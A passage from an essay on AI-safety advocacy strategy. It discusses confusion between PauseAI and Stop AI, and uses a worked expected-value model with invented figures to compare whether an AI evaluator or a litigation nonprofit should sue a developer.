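Even sympathetic readers mix up the groups. In the discussion under Elmore's post, one participant blamed PauseAI for a protest in which somebody interrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer, then learned from a friend that it was Stop AI. Elmore replied that she had thrown Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal things. If people who follow these disputes closely can make that mistake, a busy executive can too. Such confusion could also weaken any benefit that moderate groups get from a radical flank.

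So far, developers seem to distinguish between evaluators and litigants. Anthropic gave METR its best terms even though METR shares a donor with LASST. But that donor provides a very small part of METR's funding, and developers might respond differently to an evaluator that depended on it more heavily.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows why two organisations with the same beliefs about AI could reasonably make opposite choices. Confrontation is worthwhile when

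*g* × *V* > *r* × *A* + *C*

Here *g* is the added chance that the developer changes its conduct, *V* is the value of that change, *r* is the chance of losing access, *A* is the value of the access, and *C* is the direct cost. Suppose an evaluator and a litigation nonprofit are each considering a lawsuit to make a developer accept outside tests before it gives its agents internet access. The numbers below are invented, and the values are in arbitrary units of safety benefit. Each "reverses" column shows how far one input would have to move, with the others fixed, to change the decision on whether to sue.

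| Input | Evaluator | Reverses if | Litigation nonprofit | Reverses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of change (*g*) | 2% | above 9% | 5% | below 2.8% |
| Value of the change (*V*) | 500 | above 2,250 | 500 | below 280 |
| Chance of losing access (*r*) | 40% | below 5% | 80% | never |
| Value of access (*A*) | 100 | below 12.5 | 5 | above 18.75 |
| Direct cost (*C*) | 5 | never | 10 | above 21 |

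The evaluator expects a benefit of 2% × 500 = 10 and a cost of 40% × 100 + 5 = 45, so it should not sue. The nonprofit is more likely to win because it has experienced litigators. It expects a benefit of 25 and a cost of 80% × 5 + 10 = 14, so it should sue, even though the developer is twice as likely to cut it off.

The most realistic way to make suing worthwhile for the evaluator is to reduce its chance of losing access. If a law guaranteed that access, the loss from suing would fall to 5, which is low enough to justify the lawsuit. But this leaves out the damage to the evaluator's reputation for impartiality. If that damage is 15, the evaluator should not sue even with guaranteed access.

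The nonprofit should worry more about its chance of winning and its legal bills. It should drop the case if its lawyers have been optimistic and the real chance is 2%, or if a fight over subpoenas more than doubles its costs.

The nonprofit's calculation omits any harm to the evaluator. Its lawsuit is worth 11 more than it costs, and the evaluator's access is worth 100. If the lawsuit raised the chance of the developer cutting off the evaluator by more than 11 percentage points, a donor who supported both organisations would do better not to fund it or similar lawsuits. OpenAI's decision to go ahead with its outside assessors despite the nonprofits' lawsuit suggests that the real increase is smaller, but no developer has yet faced a safety lawsuit that looked likely to succeed.
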